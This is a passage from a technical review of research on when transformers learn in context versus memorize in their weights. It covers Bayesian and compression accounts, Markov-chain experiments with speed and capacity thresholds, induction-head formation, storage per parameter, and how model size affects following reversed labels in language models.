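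The mixture is also less Bayesian than its name suggests, because π stays fixed while the network reads a sequence. Full Bayesian averaging would also update π from the examples in the sequence. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with stored tasks $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, ten context examples from a new task, $w = 0.5$, should alone multiply the odds in favour of ridge by about 41. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on sequences from training tasks, where the fixed π matters less, and they name new tasks as an important extension.

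Other researchers have applied the same kind of formula within a prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the log-odds grow as $L^{1-\alpha}$ with the number of examples. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) adds a starting value $b$, which is more negative for more complex hypotheses, so the model commits to a hypothesis at $L = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. The formula's success in such a different setting may mean that transformers generally accumulate evidence this way, or that a flexible S-shaped curve fits many gradual switches.

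The weakest part of the model is the link between program length and how hard a function is for a network to learn. Some independent evidence supports a bias of this kind. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes work by Mingard and colleagues in which the prior probability of a function in a neural network falls as its compressed length increases. The same paper cautions that any usable measure of length depends on choices that the theory does not justify.

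Those choices affected the results in classification. At d = 16 and low M, the two predictors had similar losses and their programs compressed to about the same size, so the formula gave little preference to either, but the networks memorized. In these three conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues manually multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five, and even then the model underestimated memorization at some low values of M. They call the simple link between program length and complexity for the network a crucial limitation and suggest replacing it with a measure that depends on the architecture, such as the LLC. However, anyone can measure the compressed programs without a trained network.

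Turnbull and Simon raise a different problem for a penalty based on the number of tasks. They delayed memorization in transformers by changing the statistics of the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks, M, fixed. That change should have little effect on the length of a table that stores the tasks.

### Next-token training as compression

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, try to derive a preference for simplicity from the training objective. Their argument uses prequential coding, a way of compressing a dataset one item at a time. A learner predicts each item from the earlier ones, and encoding the item takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave it. The learner then updates its model and moves on. The total length is

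$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This is the next-token loss summed over a context, so training a transformer to predict the next token also trains it to compress its contexts.

The shortest description of a large dataset consists of a description of the process that generated it, followed by the data encoded under that process. A prequential code omits the description of the process, but it needs extra bits for the early data, which the learner predicts poorly. If the learner needs many examples to settle on a complicated model, the code becomes longer. Minimizing the total code length therefore favours models that fit the data and are simple enough to infer quickly.

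To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues compared ordinary next-token training with training to predict only the labels of examples already in the context, which rewards a close fit but not generalization. They passed the context through a narrow summary so that the network could not look up the label. On linear regression, sums of sine waves and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, next-token training gave lower errors on new examples when contexts were short. The advantage was larger on harder tasks and disappeared with long contexts. In a polynomial task, networks trained on past labels used unnecessary high-degree terms to fit the noise.

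Ordinary networks trained from scratch on each dataset also did worse than the next-token learner when data were scarce, but on Mastermind they overtook it with enough examples. Training a transformer on a good objective does not guarantee that it can carry out the best inference in a single pass.

Wurgaft and colleagues cite work by Elmoznino and colleagues as reaching a similar tradeoff between loss and complexity, but that work is concerned with a different kind of simplicity, that of the model a network infers from one context. On contexts from the M training tasks, dMMSE has the lowest next-token loss and therefore the shortest prequential code, so the objective alone gives no reason to learn ridge regression first.

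The gap closes if the code also has to describe the learner, a cost that Elmoznino and colleagues include in their theory but do not measure. With $t$ now counting sequences and losses in bits, the full description takes $t\,\ell_{\text{mem}} + K_{\text{mem}}$ bits with the memorizing predictor and $t\,\ell_{\text{gen}} + K_{\text{gen}}$ with the generalizing one. Memorizing gives the shorter description once

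$$t\,\Delta\ell > K_{\text{mem}} - K_{\text{gen}}$$

This is the switching condition of Wurgaft and colleagues with α = 0 and β = 1, apart from the choice of units, so their fitted exponents measure how far a transformer departs from ideal compression.

Elmoznino and colleagues prefer compression to Bayesian explanations partly because nobody observes a network's prior, so it is easy to explain any result afterwards by assuming a suitable prior. The rational model mostly avoids this criticism by estimating its prior from compressed programs, but the criticism still applies to multiplying one program's size by five to match the networks.

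### Predictable environments and the cost of learning

Ku and colleagues argue that an account of the best final strategy does not easily explain how learning reaches it. They borrow their alternative from evolutionary biology. Water fleas grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals from predators, but genetically identical fleas grow none when the water is safe. This flexibility, called plasticity, helps when conditions change and reliable cues are available. In a stable environment, selection can instead fix a trait so that it develops without the cue. The analogy compares ICL to plasticity and IWL to evolution in terms of what each is good for, not how each works.

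Ku and colleagues varied two properties of the training data. Environmental stability is how little the correct answers change between training steps, and cue reliability is how accurately the context indicates the current answer. Besides the Omniglot task with two labels per character, they used regression on sine waves $f(x) = A\sin(x+\phi)$, with ten examples in each context. In the regression task, noise in the examples made the cues less reliable. They trained 819 networks in total and tested them on contexts that conflicted with the current training task, which showed whether the outputs followed the context or the weights.

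Stable environments favoured in-weights learning (IWL), and networks shifted sharply towards it when the answers stopped changing altogether. Reliable cues favoured in-context learning (ICL), especially when the answers changed quickly. In Omniglot with fixed labels, networks could start with ICL and gradually move to IWL. In the sine task at intermediate stability, they started with IWL and only later learned to use the context.

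In the sine experiment, raising the stability also makes the tasks less varied. At each step, the new amplitude and phase are $a$ times the old ones plus $1-a$ times fresh random values, where $a$ is the stability (α in the paper). At $a = 0.8$, where the late move to ICL appeared, this averaging makes them vary only a third as much as fresh values do. A single average curve is then a fairly good answer, so the early reliance on weights may be due as much to the low variety of tasks as to their stability.

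Ku and colleagues explain why ICL comes first in Omniglot using the total loss accumulated while learning each strategy, which approximates a prequential code length for the training data. They measured this loss in environments that strongly favoured one strategy. In the sine task, as in Omniglot, the strategy that accumulated less loss appeared first. Here it was IWL, because storing one sine wave is easier than learning a general method for fitting sine waves.

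Two tasks are a small sample for such a rule, so the reversed order with only 100 characters is important further evidence. The later move to ICL in those networks is harder to interpret. Each character's label changed about once every 2,000 steps, or 25 times in a run, while the learning rate fell. Late in training, the weights may have adjusted too slowly to keep up, which would make recall less accurate and favour ICL. Repeating the runs with a constant learning rate would test this.

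The measured cost could help where the length of compressed programs fails to predict which strategy a network favors. With few items to memorize, the classification networks of Wurgaft and colleagues favored recall, although both programs were about equally long. The 100-character networks also favored recall at first. Replacing program length with the measured cost might remove the need for the factor-of-five correction, but it would require training networks on each strategy before making a prediction.

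## Markov chains with a speed threshold and a capacity threshold

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, a one-layer network generalized at high task diversity because it memorized slowly, not because it lacked capacity. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that both slow memorization and limited capacity matter in a two-layer transformer, each with its own threshold in the number of tasks, M. With fewer than about 94 tasks, the network memorizes without reaching the best generalizing solution. With more than about 7,000, they estimate, it would keep that solution however long it trained. Between the two thresholds, it reaches that solution but later loses it.

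### Four ways to predict the next state

Each task is a Markov chain on d states, with a d × d table giving the probability $T_{ab}$ of moving from state $a$ to state $b$. Park, Lubana and colleagues set up this problem in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. Before training, they drew M random tables with d = 10. For each training sequence, they picked one of the M chains and ran it for L = 512 steps, and a two-layer transformer had to predict every next state. Every sequence was new, so the transformer could memorize the chains but not the sequences. (Park, Lubana and colleagues write N, l and k for M, L and d, while Gibson and colleagues write K, N and C.)

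Four strategies accounted for the network's behaviour. They differ in whether they use stored chains and in what they take from the context:

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Identifies a stored chain by its state frequencies, then predicts with that chain's table | Identifies a stored chain by its transitions, then predicts with that chain's table |
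| Generalizing | Predicts each state in proportion to its frequency in the context | Predicts what has followed the current state in the context |

Suppose the context has 256 states, 30 of which are B. The current state is A, which has occurred 20 times before, and B followed it 8 times. The single-state generalizing strategy gives B a probability of $(30+1)/(256+10) = 0.12$. The pair strategy gives it $(8+1)/(20+10) = 0.30$, which is the urn rule applied only to the states that followed A.

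The memorizing strategies weight each stored chain by how well it fits the context $s_1, \dots, s_L$. The strategy that uses pairs of consecutive states gives chain $k$ a weight proportional to $\prod_i T^{(k)}_{s_{i-1}s_i}$. The strategy that uses single states gives it a weight proportional to $\prod_i p^{(k)}_{s_i}$, where $p^{(k)}_a$ is the long-run share of time that chain $k$ spends in state $a$. Many chains have similar shares, so the single-state strategy identifies the chain less reliably as $M$ grows.

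An ideal learner gets the lowest loss on the training chains by memorizing with pairs, and the lowest loss on new chains by generalizing with pairs. The gap between the two strategies on training chains closes slowly as sequences get longer. In calculations by Gibson and colleagues for M = 128, the pair memorizer came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while the pair generalizer needed about 10,000 to become comparable. Training on sequences of a few hundred states therefore keeps favoring memorization.

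Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. The first shuffled the context, which destroys the information in pairs but leaves the frequencies unchanged, so it harms only the pair strategies. The second checked whether the network's predictions on a new chain were closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of new random tables, as they should be if the network is memorizing. They also fitted the network's outputs on training chains as a weighted average of the four strategies. The same weights predicted its error on new chains, including the rise that marks transience. At M = 64, for example, generalizing with pairs dominated early in training but was slowly replaced by memorizing with pairs after about 1,000 steps.

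Gibson and colleagues repeated the experiment with L = 256 and up to a million training steps. At every M, the network first predicted from single-state frequencies. Below the first threshold, it went on to memorize, first with single states and then gradually with pairs. Above the threshold, it switched abruptly to generalizing with pairs, at a time that did not depend on M.

### The two pair circuits

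The generalizing circuit is an induction head that averages over several matches. Layer 1 tags each position with the previous state, and layer 2 averages the states at the positions whose tag equals the current state. No part of this circuit needs to grow as the number of chains increases.

To memorize with pairs, the network uses what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. Layer 1 again supplies the previous state, and its MLP turns each neighbouring pair into a vector. Layer 2's attention averages these vectors over the whole context, and its MLP combines the average with the current state to produce a prediction:

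$$v = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\text{enc}(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \text{prediction} = \text{dec}(s_L, v)$$

The average $v$ is the task vector. The encoder has to be nonlinear, because if it only added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, averaging would preserve only the single-state frequencies.

When the researchers replaced one sequence's task vector with another's, the network made predictions using the other sequence's chain. The later MLP therefore gets its information about the chain from this vector. At M = 64 and 128, the full circuit was less tidy, and a network restricted to the connections above performed poorly, but swapping task vectors still had the same effect.

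### How long the generalizing circuit takes to form

Gibson and colleagues calculated how long an induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer without an MLP. They trained it on a new chain for every sequence, so there was nothing to memorize. Since all states are statistically alike, the attention matrices reduce to a few numbers, and only two numbers in the attention layers grow during training. One, δ, sets how strongly layer 1 attends to the previous state. The other, β, sets how strongly layer 2 attends to positions where layer 1's output contains the current state. Both are large once the induction head has formed.

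The prediction is a weighted mixture of four sources: the current state, layer 1's average, layer 2's average of the original states, and layer 2's average of layer 1's outputs. Training quickly removes the current state from the mixture. At β = δ = 0, the other three sources each have a weight of one third and return the single-state frequencies, and the loss stays on a plateau.

If we replace the counts in the context by their long-run averages, the loss near this plateau changes only through the product βδ, because pairing is useless without matching and matching is useless without pairing. The surface would then be flat at the starting point, and making both numbers negative would lower the loss as much as making both positive. A more careful calculation finds two small biases that tilt the surface towards positive values:

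$$\ell \approx \ell_0 - c_\beta\,\beta - c_\delta\,\delta$$

where $\ell_0$ is the loss on the plateau.

The bias in δ comes from the state just before the current one. Averaged over states and random chains, the probability of being back in the same state after two steps is 10.8%, compared with an average long-run frequency of 10%. The previous state is therefore a slightly better guess for the next one than its frequency suggests. Summed over the d states, the excess is

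$$F = \frac{d-1}{d^2+d} = \frac{9}{110} \approx 0.08$$

Only one of the L positions provides this hint, and layer 1's average has a weight of one third in the prediction, so $c_\delta \approx F/(3L)$.

The bias in β arises because layer 1 at first gives position $i$ the average of all the states up to that point. If B often follows A, then A has often just occurred at a position that holds B, and the average there contains slightly too much A. The excess is of order $1/i$. When the current state is A, attending to positions with extra A therefore favours B, which is the right prediction. Adding up $1/i$ over the context gives the harmonic sum $H_L \approx \ln L + 0.58$. At the start, layer 2 spreads its attention over all L positions, so

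$$c_\beta \approx \frac{I\,H_L}{3L}, \qquad I = \left\langle\sum_a p_a^2\left(\sum_b \frac{T_{ab}^2}{p_b} - 1\right)\right\rangle$$

with the angle brackets denoting an average over chains. The quantity $I$ measures how much the next state depends on the current one. It cannot be negative, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $1 = (\sum_b T_{ab})^2 \le \sum_b T_{ab}^2/p_b$, with equality only if every $T_{ab}$ equals $p_b$.

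Gradient descent therefore raises β at the constant rate $c_\beta$. Once β and δ are of order 1, the loss drops sharply and the circuit forms. Since β grows faster than δ, it sets the time:

$$t_{\text{gen}} \propto \frac{L}{\log L}$$

Lengthening the context from 256 to 1,024 states multiplies this time by about 3.2. The formula applies to a network that predicts only the state after the full context. If the network predicts at every position, shorter contexts contribute stronger gradients, and the time becomes proportional to $2L/(\log L)^2$. The same lengthening then multiplies the time by about 2.6.

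To test the explanation, the researchers redrew the second-to-last state of each sequence after generating it. This removes the direct bias in δ but leaves the bias in β. Then δ can grow only through its coupling to β, at a rate proportional to β. Since β grows in proportion to $t$, δ should grow as $t^2$. In the simplified transformer, β grew linearly with or without the change, while the change made δ's growth quadratic instead of linear, as predicted.

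Layer 1's single-state average directly drives the change in δ, although the finished circuit does not use that average. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) had reported evidence that the single-state solution may delay the pair solution. The two findings are compatible because the simpler solution can reduce the loss left to learn from while still moving the weights in a useful direction.

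The scope of the time law is less certain. It held in a larger two-layer network with learned embeddings when Gibson and colleagues used plain gradient descent and a simple position encoding. With AdamW, an optimizer that rescales gradients by their typical size, the time hardly depended on L when the network predicted at every position. The predicted scaling also failed with rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares. The transformer in which they measured the thresholds used both AdamW and rotary encoding. For that transformer, the theory explains why the generalizing circuit forms abruptly and at a time independent of M, but it does not predict the time itself.

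### The first threshold

At about M = 94, the generalizing circuit starts to form soon enough to beat the single-state memorizer. Gibson and colleagues explain this with a gate θ (ϑ in the paper) that mixes the two circuits' predictions. If $q_{\text{gen}}$ and $q_{\text{mem}}$ are the probabilities they give to the correct next state, the mixture gives it

$$q = \theta\,q_{\text{gen}} + (1-\theta)\,q_{\text{mem}}$$

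As in the gated two-predictor model, gradient descent moves the gate towards the circuit that is currently better. Here the gate also affects how fast each circuit learns. Because the loss is $-\log q$, the gradient that trains the generalizing circuit has a factor of $\theta/q$, and the gradient that trains the memorizing circuit has a factor of $(1-\theta)/q$. As the gate moves towards the better circuit, the other circuit's factor shrinks, which slows its learning.

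Suppose $q_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.1, $q_{\text{mem}}$ is 0.3 and the gate starts at 0.5. The generalizing circuit's factor is $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. If the gate falls to 0.1 before either circuit improves, the factor is $0.1/0.28 = 0.36$, and the generalizing circuit learns at a seventh of its earlier speed. When the gate learns faster than the circuits, one circuit's small early lead can decide the outcome even if the other would eventually do better.

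The researchers located the threshold by measuring how strongly layer 2 attended to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Near the threshold, this attention either became strong or stayed weak. In each of 64 networks trained at M = 94 with different random seeds, the generalizing circuit either formed early or had not formed after 50,000 steps. The one-layer race model predicts the same split.

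Generalization could take over as M grows because it wins a race with memorization, or solely because the ideal loss of memorizing with single states rises above that of generalizing with pairs. Two interventions on learning speed help to separate these explanations. The first cut the gradient on layer 1's attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing the network's predictions at any given weights or what it could store. Memorizing with single states does not require this attention, so the change slowed only generalizing with pairs. The researchers also trained for ten times as long to allow for the slower learning, and the threshold roughly doubled.

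In the second intervention, they gave layer 2's MLP a learned vector for the true chain, so the network no longer had to infer the chain. This sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold. The test is less clean because the vector also makes memorization more accurate, especially in short contexts, so the first intervention is better evidence that speed matters. The theory predicts the direction of the shift but cannot predict 94 or the factor of two, because it has no formula for how long this network takes to memorize M chains.

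The earlier experiments by Park and colleagues are also consistent with a race between strategies. Learned position encodings delayed the pair strategies, and at M = 128 the network spent a long time memorizing with single states before using pairs. When each token showed the last transition as well as the current state, the network no longer had to build pairs with attention, and the phase of single-state memorizing disappeared. Making the network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for pair generalization from 64 to 1,024. Park and colleagues attribute this to faster memorization in the wider network. However, they kept the total computation fixed, so the wider network also trained for fewer steps. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) report in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* that a transformer must exceed a certain size to estimate transition probabilities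 from context at all, so extra size does not always favour memorization.

### The second threshold

Between the thresholds, the network first generalizes and then starts to memorize. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay from the abrupt formation of the generalizing circuit until the training loss fell below that of the ideal pair generalizer, which is possible only with stored information about the chains. The delay grew with M approximately as

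$$\Delta t \propto (M_2^* - M)^{-2}, \qquad M_2^* \approx 7{,}000$$

This predicts a delay $(6{,}000/3{,}000)^2 = 4$ times as long at 4,000 chains as at 1,000, and $(6{,}000/1{,}000)^2 = 36$ times as long at 6,000. The predicted delay becomes infinite at 7,000.

Nobody can observe an infinite delay, so the estimate of the capacity threshold depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The main runs used at most 1,024 chains, a range in which different curves are hard to tell apart. From very small M to M = 1,000, the delay grows by 36% under the fitted law, by 35% with an exponent of 3 and a threshold of 10,500, and by 33% under the exponential $e^{M/3{,}500}$, which has no threshold. Only runs with several thousand chains can distinguish these curves, and memorization takes longest to appear in those runs.

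A second estimate uses the share of chains that the network memorizes. The researchers counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 below that of the ideal pair generalizer. Above about 256 chains, the network memorized only some of them. The researchers fitted a curve to the share over training to estimate its final value, then extrapolated the final values in M with a straight line, which reached zero at about 5,000 chains. They regard the two estimates as consistent, but at 6,000 chains the first predicts a long delay before memorization and the second predicts no memorization. The straight line is also an assumption. If the network had room for a fixed number of chains, the share would shrink as M grew but never reach zero.

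A capacity limit is plausible at this scale. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, nine in each of its table's ten rows, because the ten probabilities in a row must add up to 1. The transformer has about 91,000 weights, including about 33,000 in layer 2's MLP. The 94 chains at the first threshold contain fewer than 8,500 free probabilities, while 7,000 chains contain 630,000, about seven times the number of weights. This count does not predict the capacity threshold, because the network can beat the generalizing strategy without storing every table exactly. But a shortage of storage is much more plausible here than in the regression networks that stopped memorizing at 362 tasks.

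### Why the decoder is the bottleneck

To find out which part of the memorizing circuit runs out of capacity, Gibson and colleagues built the task recognition head as a separate model. They supplied the neighbouring pairs directly and replaced layer 2's attention with an exact average. This left an encoder MLP, a task vector whose size they could choose, and a decoder MLP. They then looked for the largest M at which the model could still reach a lower training loss than the ideal pair generalizer.

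Adding a second hidden layer to the encoder hardly changed this value, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered it by a factor of ten or more, from thousands of chains to hundreds. The difference makes sense because the encoder has only $d^2 = 100$ possible pairs to represent, however many chains there are, while the decoder has to store a table for every chain and retrieve the row for the current state.

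When the task vector had fewer than 100 numbers, the limit on M grew roughly exponentially with the vector's size. A likely reason is that the number of regions a decoder can distinguish grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. With 100 or more numbers, the vector can hold the whole table of pair counts, and the decoder can then learn to generalize from those counts without an induction head. Similarly, when the researchers forced layer 2 of the full transformer to attend evenly to every position, the pair-generalizing phase was missing in narrow networks but returned once the network's vectors had more than about 100 numbers. A task recognition head therefore memorizes only when its task vector is too small to hold all the pair counts.

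The separate model is better evidence for where the bottleneck is than for the value of 7,000. Its reference version has two hidden layers in the decoder, whereas the corresponding MLP in the transformer has one. When the decoder had only one hidden layer, the separate model's limit was in the hundreds. The researchers also stopped each run after 400,000 steps, so a deeper decoder might have raised the limit partly by learning faster. Training the separate model for longer at values of M just above its limit would show whether the limit depends on training time.

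### Two causes at different values of M

Speed determines whether the network generalizes before it memorizes, and capacity may determine whether it can memorize later. The one-layer network might also have shown a capacity threshold at a much larger M than the researchers tested.

The number of free parameters in a task should also affect both thresholds. A chain with only two states has two free parameters instead of 90, so it should be quicker to learn and easier to store. Park and colleagues found that pair generalization almost never appeared with two-state chains, even when there were 2,048 of them. Quicker learning and easier storage could each explain this result, so it does not distinguish between them.

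A finite second threshold would limit two of the earlier theories. The free energy formula and the rational model both predict that the network eventually switches from generalizing to memorizing at every finite M, provided the memorizing predictor has the lower loss. At 7,000 chains, the ideal memorizing predictor still has the lower loss. But if the network can only store a version too inaccurate to beat the generalizing predictor, that condition isn't met, and more training would not cause the switch.

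The fitted delay also implies that an experiment of fixed length would underestimate the diversity threshold. If we ignore the short time needed to generalize first, memorization has begun by step $t$ only if $M$ is below $M_2^* - B/\sqrt{t}$, where $B$ is a constant. Training four times as long would halve the gap between the observed threshold and $M_2^*$. Close to $M_2^*$, the observed threshold would move so little that it could look fixed.

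## How model size changes the balance

A larger network can store more, and it may memorize faster and have a weaker preference for simple solutions. All three effects should favour in-weights learning (IWL), unless extra size helps in-context learning (ICL) just as much. Experiments on small tasks mostly support this prediction, with one clear exception. Larger language models, however, have often followed their context more readily than smaller ones, even when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

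### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small GPT-style transformers on random sequences, which leave nothing to generalize. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained network's predictions make it possible to encode a sequence in 100 bits, the network has memorized the other 604. The total memorized rose with the number of sequences and levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

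Such estimates depend on the task and the length of training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applied a similar method to random answers for short inputs and estimated 0.785 bits per parameter. In a training run of fixed length, a network can also store less when it has too much to memorize. One of Morris and colleagues' networks stored about 3.6 million bits from datasets of moderate size, but only 2.95 million from 4 million sequences and 1.98 million from 8 million. They expect that more passes through the data would have closed the gap.

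Even by the lower estimate, the connections between two 512-unit layers in Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network could alone store about 206,000 bits, twenty times what 10,000 binary labels require. This fits their finding that learning speed set the threshold. By contrast, the Markov-chain transformer's estimated capacity threshold is 7,000 chains. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store only about half a bit for each free probability in that many chains.

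Morris and colleagues measured memorization of ordinary text as the information a model stored about its training sequences beyond what a stronger reference model could predict. When trained on the same amount of text, larger models memorized more. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about each sequence and its loss on new text began to fall. With enough data, the models completed training sequences no more often than unseen ones. One explanation is that a network without room to store each example separately has to store what the examples have in common.

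Large language models are far beyond that point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens can store one bit for every 520 tokens. It can still memorize facts that recur, and those are the closest counterpart to the item-label pairs in small tasks. (Morris and colleagues had removed duplicate sequences from their text.)

### Size and the speed of memorizing

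*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* also measured how size affects speed. Its two-layer transformers learned modular division, and separate copies memorized random answers containing the same amount of information. Let P be the number of parameters and $f$ the share of the network's capacity that the random answers would fill. The time to memorize grew roughly as $e^{15.5f}$, while the time to generalize fell as $P^{-1.11}$. Doubling P halves $f$, so the benefit for memorization depends on how full the network would have been:

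| Share of capacity filled, before and after doubling P | Memorization speeds up by | Generalization speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 22 times | 2.2 times |
| 20% to 10% | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 10% to 5% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 4% to 2% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |

If these fits hold, making the network larger favours memorization only while the data would fill more than about a tenth of it. The fits are rough, and a separate fit of memorization time gave an exponent of 11.1 instead of 15.5.

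Many of the smaller networks had enough capacity to memorize but generalized without memorizing first. Across ten datasets, the size at which the two measured learning times crossed closely tracked the size at which networks began to memorize first. The crossing point was typically 48% too high, but it predicted that size better than capacity alone did. However, modular division is not an in-context task, and a copying circuit may speed up differently as a network grows.

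### A smaller penalty for complexity

In the rational model, larger networks have a weaker preference for simple solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues varied only the width of the transformer's MLP layers, using 32, 256 or 512 units in their main experiments. Wider MLPs shifted the balance towards memorization, so a network needed a higher task diversity M to generalize. The fitted exponent β, which determines how heavily the rational model penalizes program length, fell exponentially with width.

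A small change in β can greatly change when the switch to memorizing happens. In the earlier invented example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 makes it happen after about 14,000 steps instead of about 120,000.

But β is a fitted number that partly determines how steeply the switching time rises with M. If a wider network memorizes large sets of tasks faster, its switching time will also rise less steeply, and the fitted β will be smaller. The result therefore does not show that a preference for simplicity exists separately from learning speed. Measuring memorization time separately at each width, as in the modular division experiments, would show how much of the fall in β is due to faster memorization.

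### Wider embeddings and deeper networks

The exception is widening the embeddings, so that more numbers represent each token. In Singh and colleagues' Omniglot experiments, this raised the peak of ICL and slowed its decline. Larger embeddings also helped networks trained on data that only IWL could solve, but did not consistently help those trained on data that only ICL could solve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the two strategies compete for space in the vectors that pass between layers, and that larger vectors reduce this competition. Alternatively, larger embeddings may have made matching slightly more precise. Singh and colleagues compared accuracy, which can miss a small difference in loss.

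Wurgaft and colleagues' result may be compatible with this, because a wider MLP adds storage without enlarging the vectors that both strategies share. Total parameter count therefore doesn't reliably predict which strategy will benefit.

Depth had no consistent effect in Singh and colleagues' runs, although their 18-layer network had a lower ICL peak than the 12-layer one. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a clearer difference over 40 million training steps, with four seeds per network. Their 12-layer network retained less ICL and acquired more IWL than either a 4-layer network or a looped network that applies its four layers three times. The looped network does as much computation per prediction as the 12-layer one but has a third of the transformer weights, so the number of separate weights seems to matter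 more than the number of processing steps.

Storage is probably only part of the explanation, because the extra layers slowed the learning of copying even when memorizing could not help. When Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, the 12-layer network still learned ICL later than the others, although all of them came close to 100% accuracy within a million steps.

### What larger attention layers pick up

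Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, propose a theory in which larger networks use more of the information in the context, including information that does not help. They simplify a transformer to one attention layer without the usual softmax and train it on noiseless linear regression, with a new task for every sequence. Its prediction for a query $x_q$ is

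$$\hat y = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\,x_i^\top U x_q$$

The network's size is the rank $r$ of the learned matrix $U$, or the number of independent directions in which the network can compare inputs. The inputs vary more in some directions than in others, with variances $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$.

In a long context, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches the task vector with each component multiplied by that direction's variance. The best $U$ undoes this by multiplying direction $j$ by

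$$v_j = \frac{L}{(L+1)\lambda_j + \sum_k \lambda_k} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda_j}$$

If the network can use only $r$ directions, the best choice is to keep these values for the $r$ directions with the largest variance and ignore the rest. Omitting direction $j$ adds about $\lambda_j$ to the average squared error, so this choice adds the least error.

At test time, the context has $L_{\text{test}}$ examples with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. (The paper writes N and M for $L$ and $L_{\text{test}}$.) Let $S$ be the variance of the correct answer, and $R$ the part of it that comes from directions the network ignores. After training on long contexts, the expected squared error is approximately

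$$R + \frac{(S-R) + r\,(S+\sigma^2)}{L_{\text{test}}}$$

A larger network reduces $R$ but must estimate more quantities from the same few examples. Suppose $S = \sigma^2 = 1$, the context has 16 examples, and four directions contain all the useful information. The error is 0.56 at $r = 4$ and 1.56 at $r = 12$. Here, an extra direction reduces the error only if it accounts for more than $2/15$ (about 13%) of the variance in the correct answer.

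Shi and colleagues find the same pattern in a model whose size is measured by its number of attention heads. Each label is the product of two hidden features with values +1 or −1, and most tasks use features from a small set of important ones. The smaller network covers only the important features, while the larger one covers all of them and lets in more noise. When two of eight features are important, the smaller network lets in half as much noise as the larger one.

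The theory predicts that larger models will lose more accuracy when some labels in the context are wrong. Tests on Llama language models with up to 70 billion parameters supported this prediction. The larger models did better with correct labels but lost more accuracy as the researchers flipped a growing share of them.

Unlike noisy labels, fully reversed labels give the context a consistent rule. In the regression model, reversing all the labels reverses the prediction at every $r$. In the model with several heads, the best heads come in pairs whose combined output stays the same when all the labels are reversed, so the model doesn't follow the new rule at any size. Neither model contains a stored answer for the context to override. The theory can explain why larger models are more sensitive to noise, but not why only large models would follow a consistent reversal.

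### Reversed labels in language models

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave language models 16 examples of each class with every label reversed, so that positive reviews, for instance, were labelled "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so accuracy well below one half means that a model is following the context. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models mostly stayed at or above one half.

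Size was not the only cause, since GPT-3's accuracy fell no lower than about 50% even at 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM is a better comparison because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data. Accuracy in that family fell as low as 31%, and again only the larger models could follow reversed labels.

Newer models do not show such a clear division by size. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight examples with reversed labels. The model's accuracy on two sentiment datasets fell from above 90% to just under 50%. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot reverse label meanings from a few examples. But accuracy was still falling as the number of examples rose from one to eight, so more examples might have pushed it well below 50%.

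In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a language model came to follow reversed sentiment labels, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks. The model size needed to override stored knowledge therefore depends on the task, the training and the number of examples.

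### Why small tasks and language models differ

To follow reversed labels, a model must work out the new rule and use it instead of the old one. Wei and colleagues partly separated these two steps by replacing the labels with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", for which the model has no stored answer. This change reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and did well only at 540 billion. Larger models were better at learning from the context even when nothing in their weights contradicted it.

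Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels from context but less likely to follow reversed labels over what it had already learned. At 8 billion parameters, tuning raised accuracy with arbitrary labels by 9.6 percentage points. When labels were reversed, accuracy measured against the original labels would fall below 50% if a model consistently followed the reversed ones, but no tuned PaLM model of any size fell clearly below that level.

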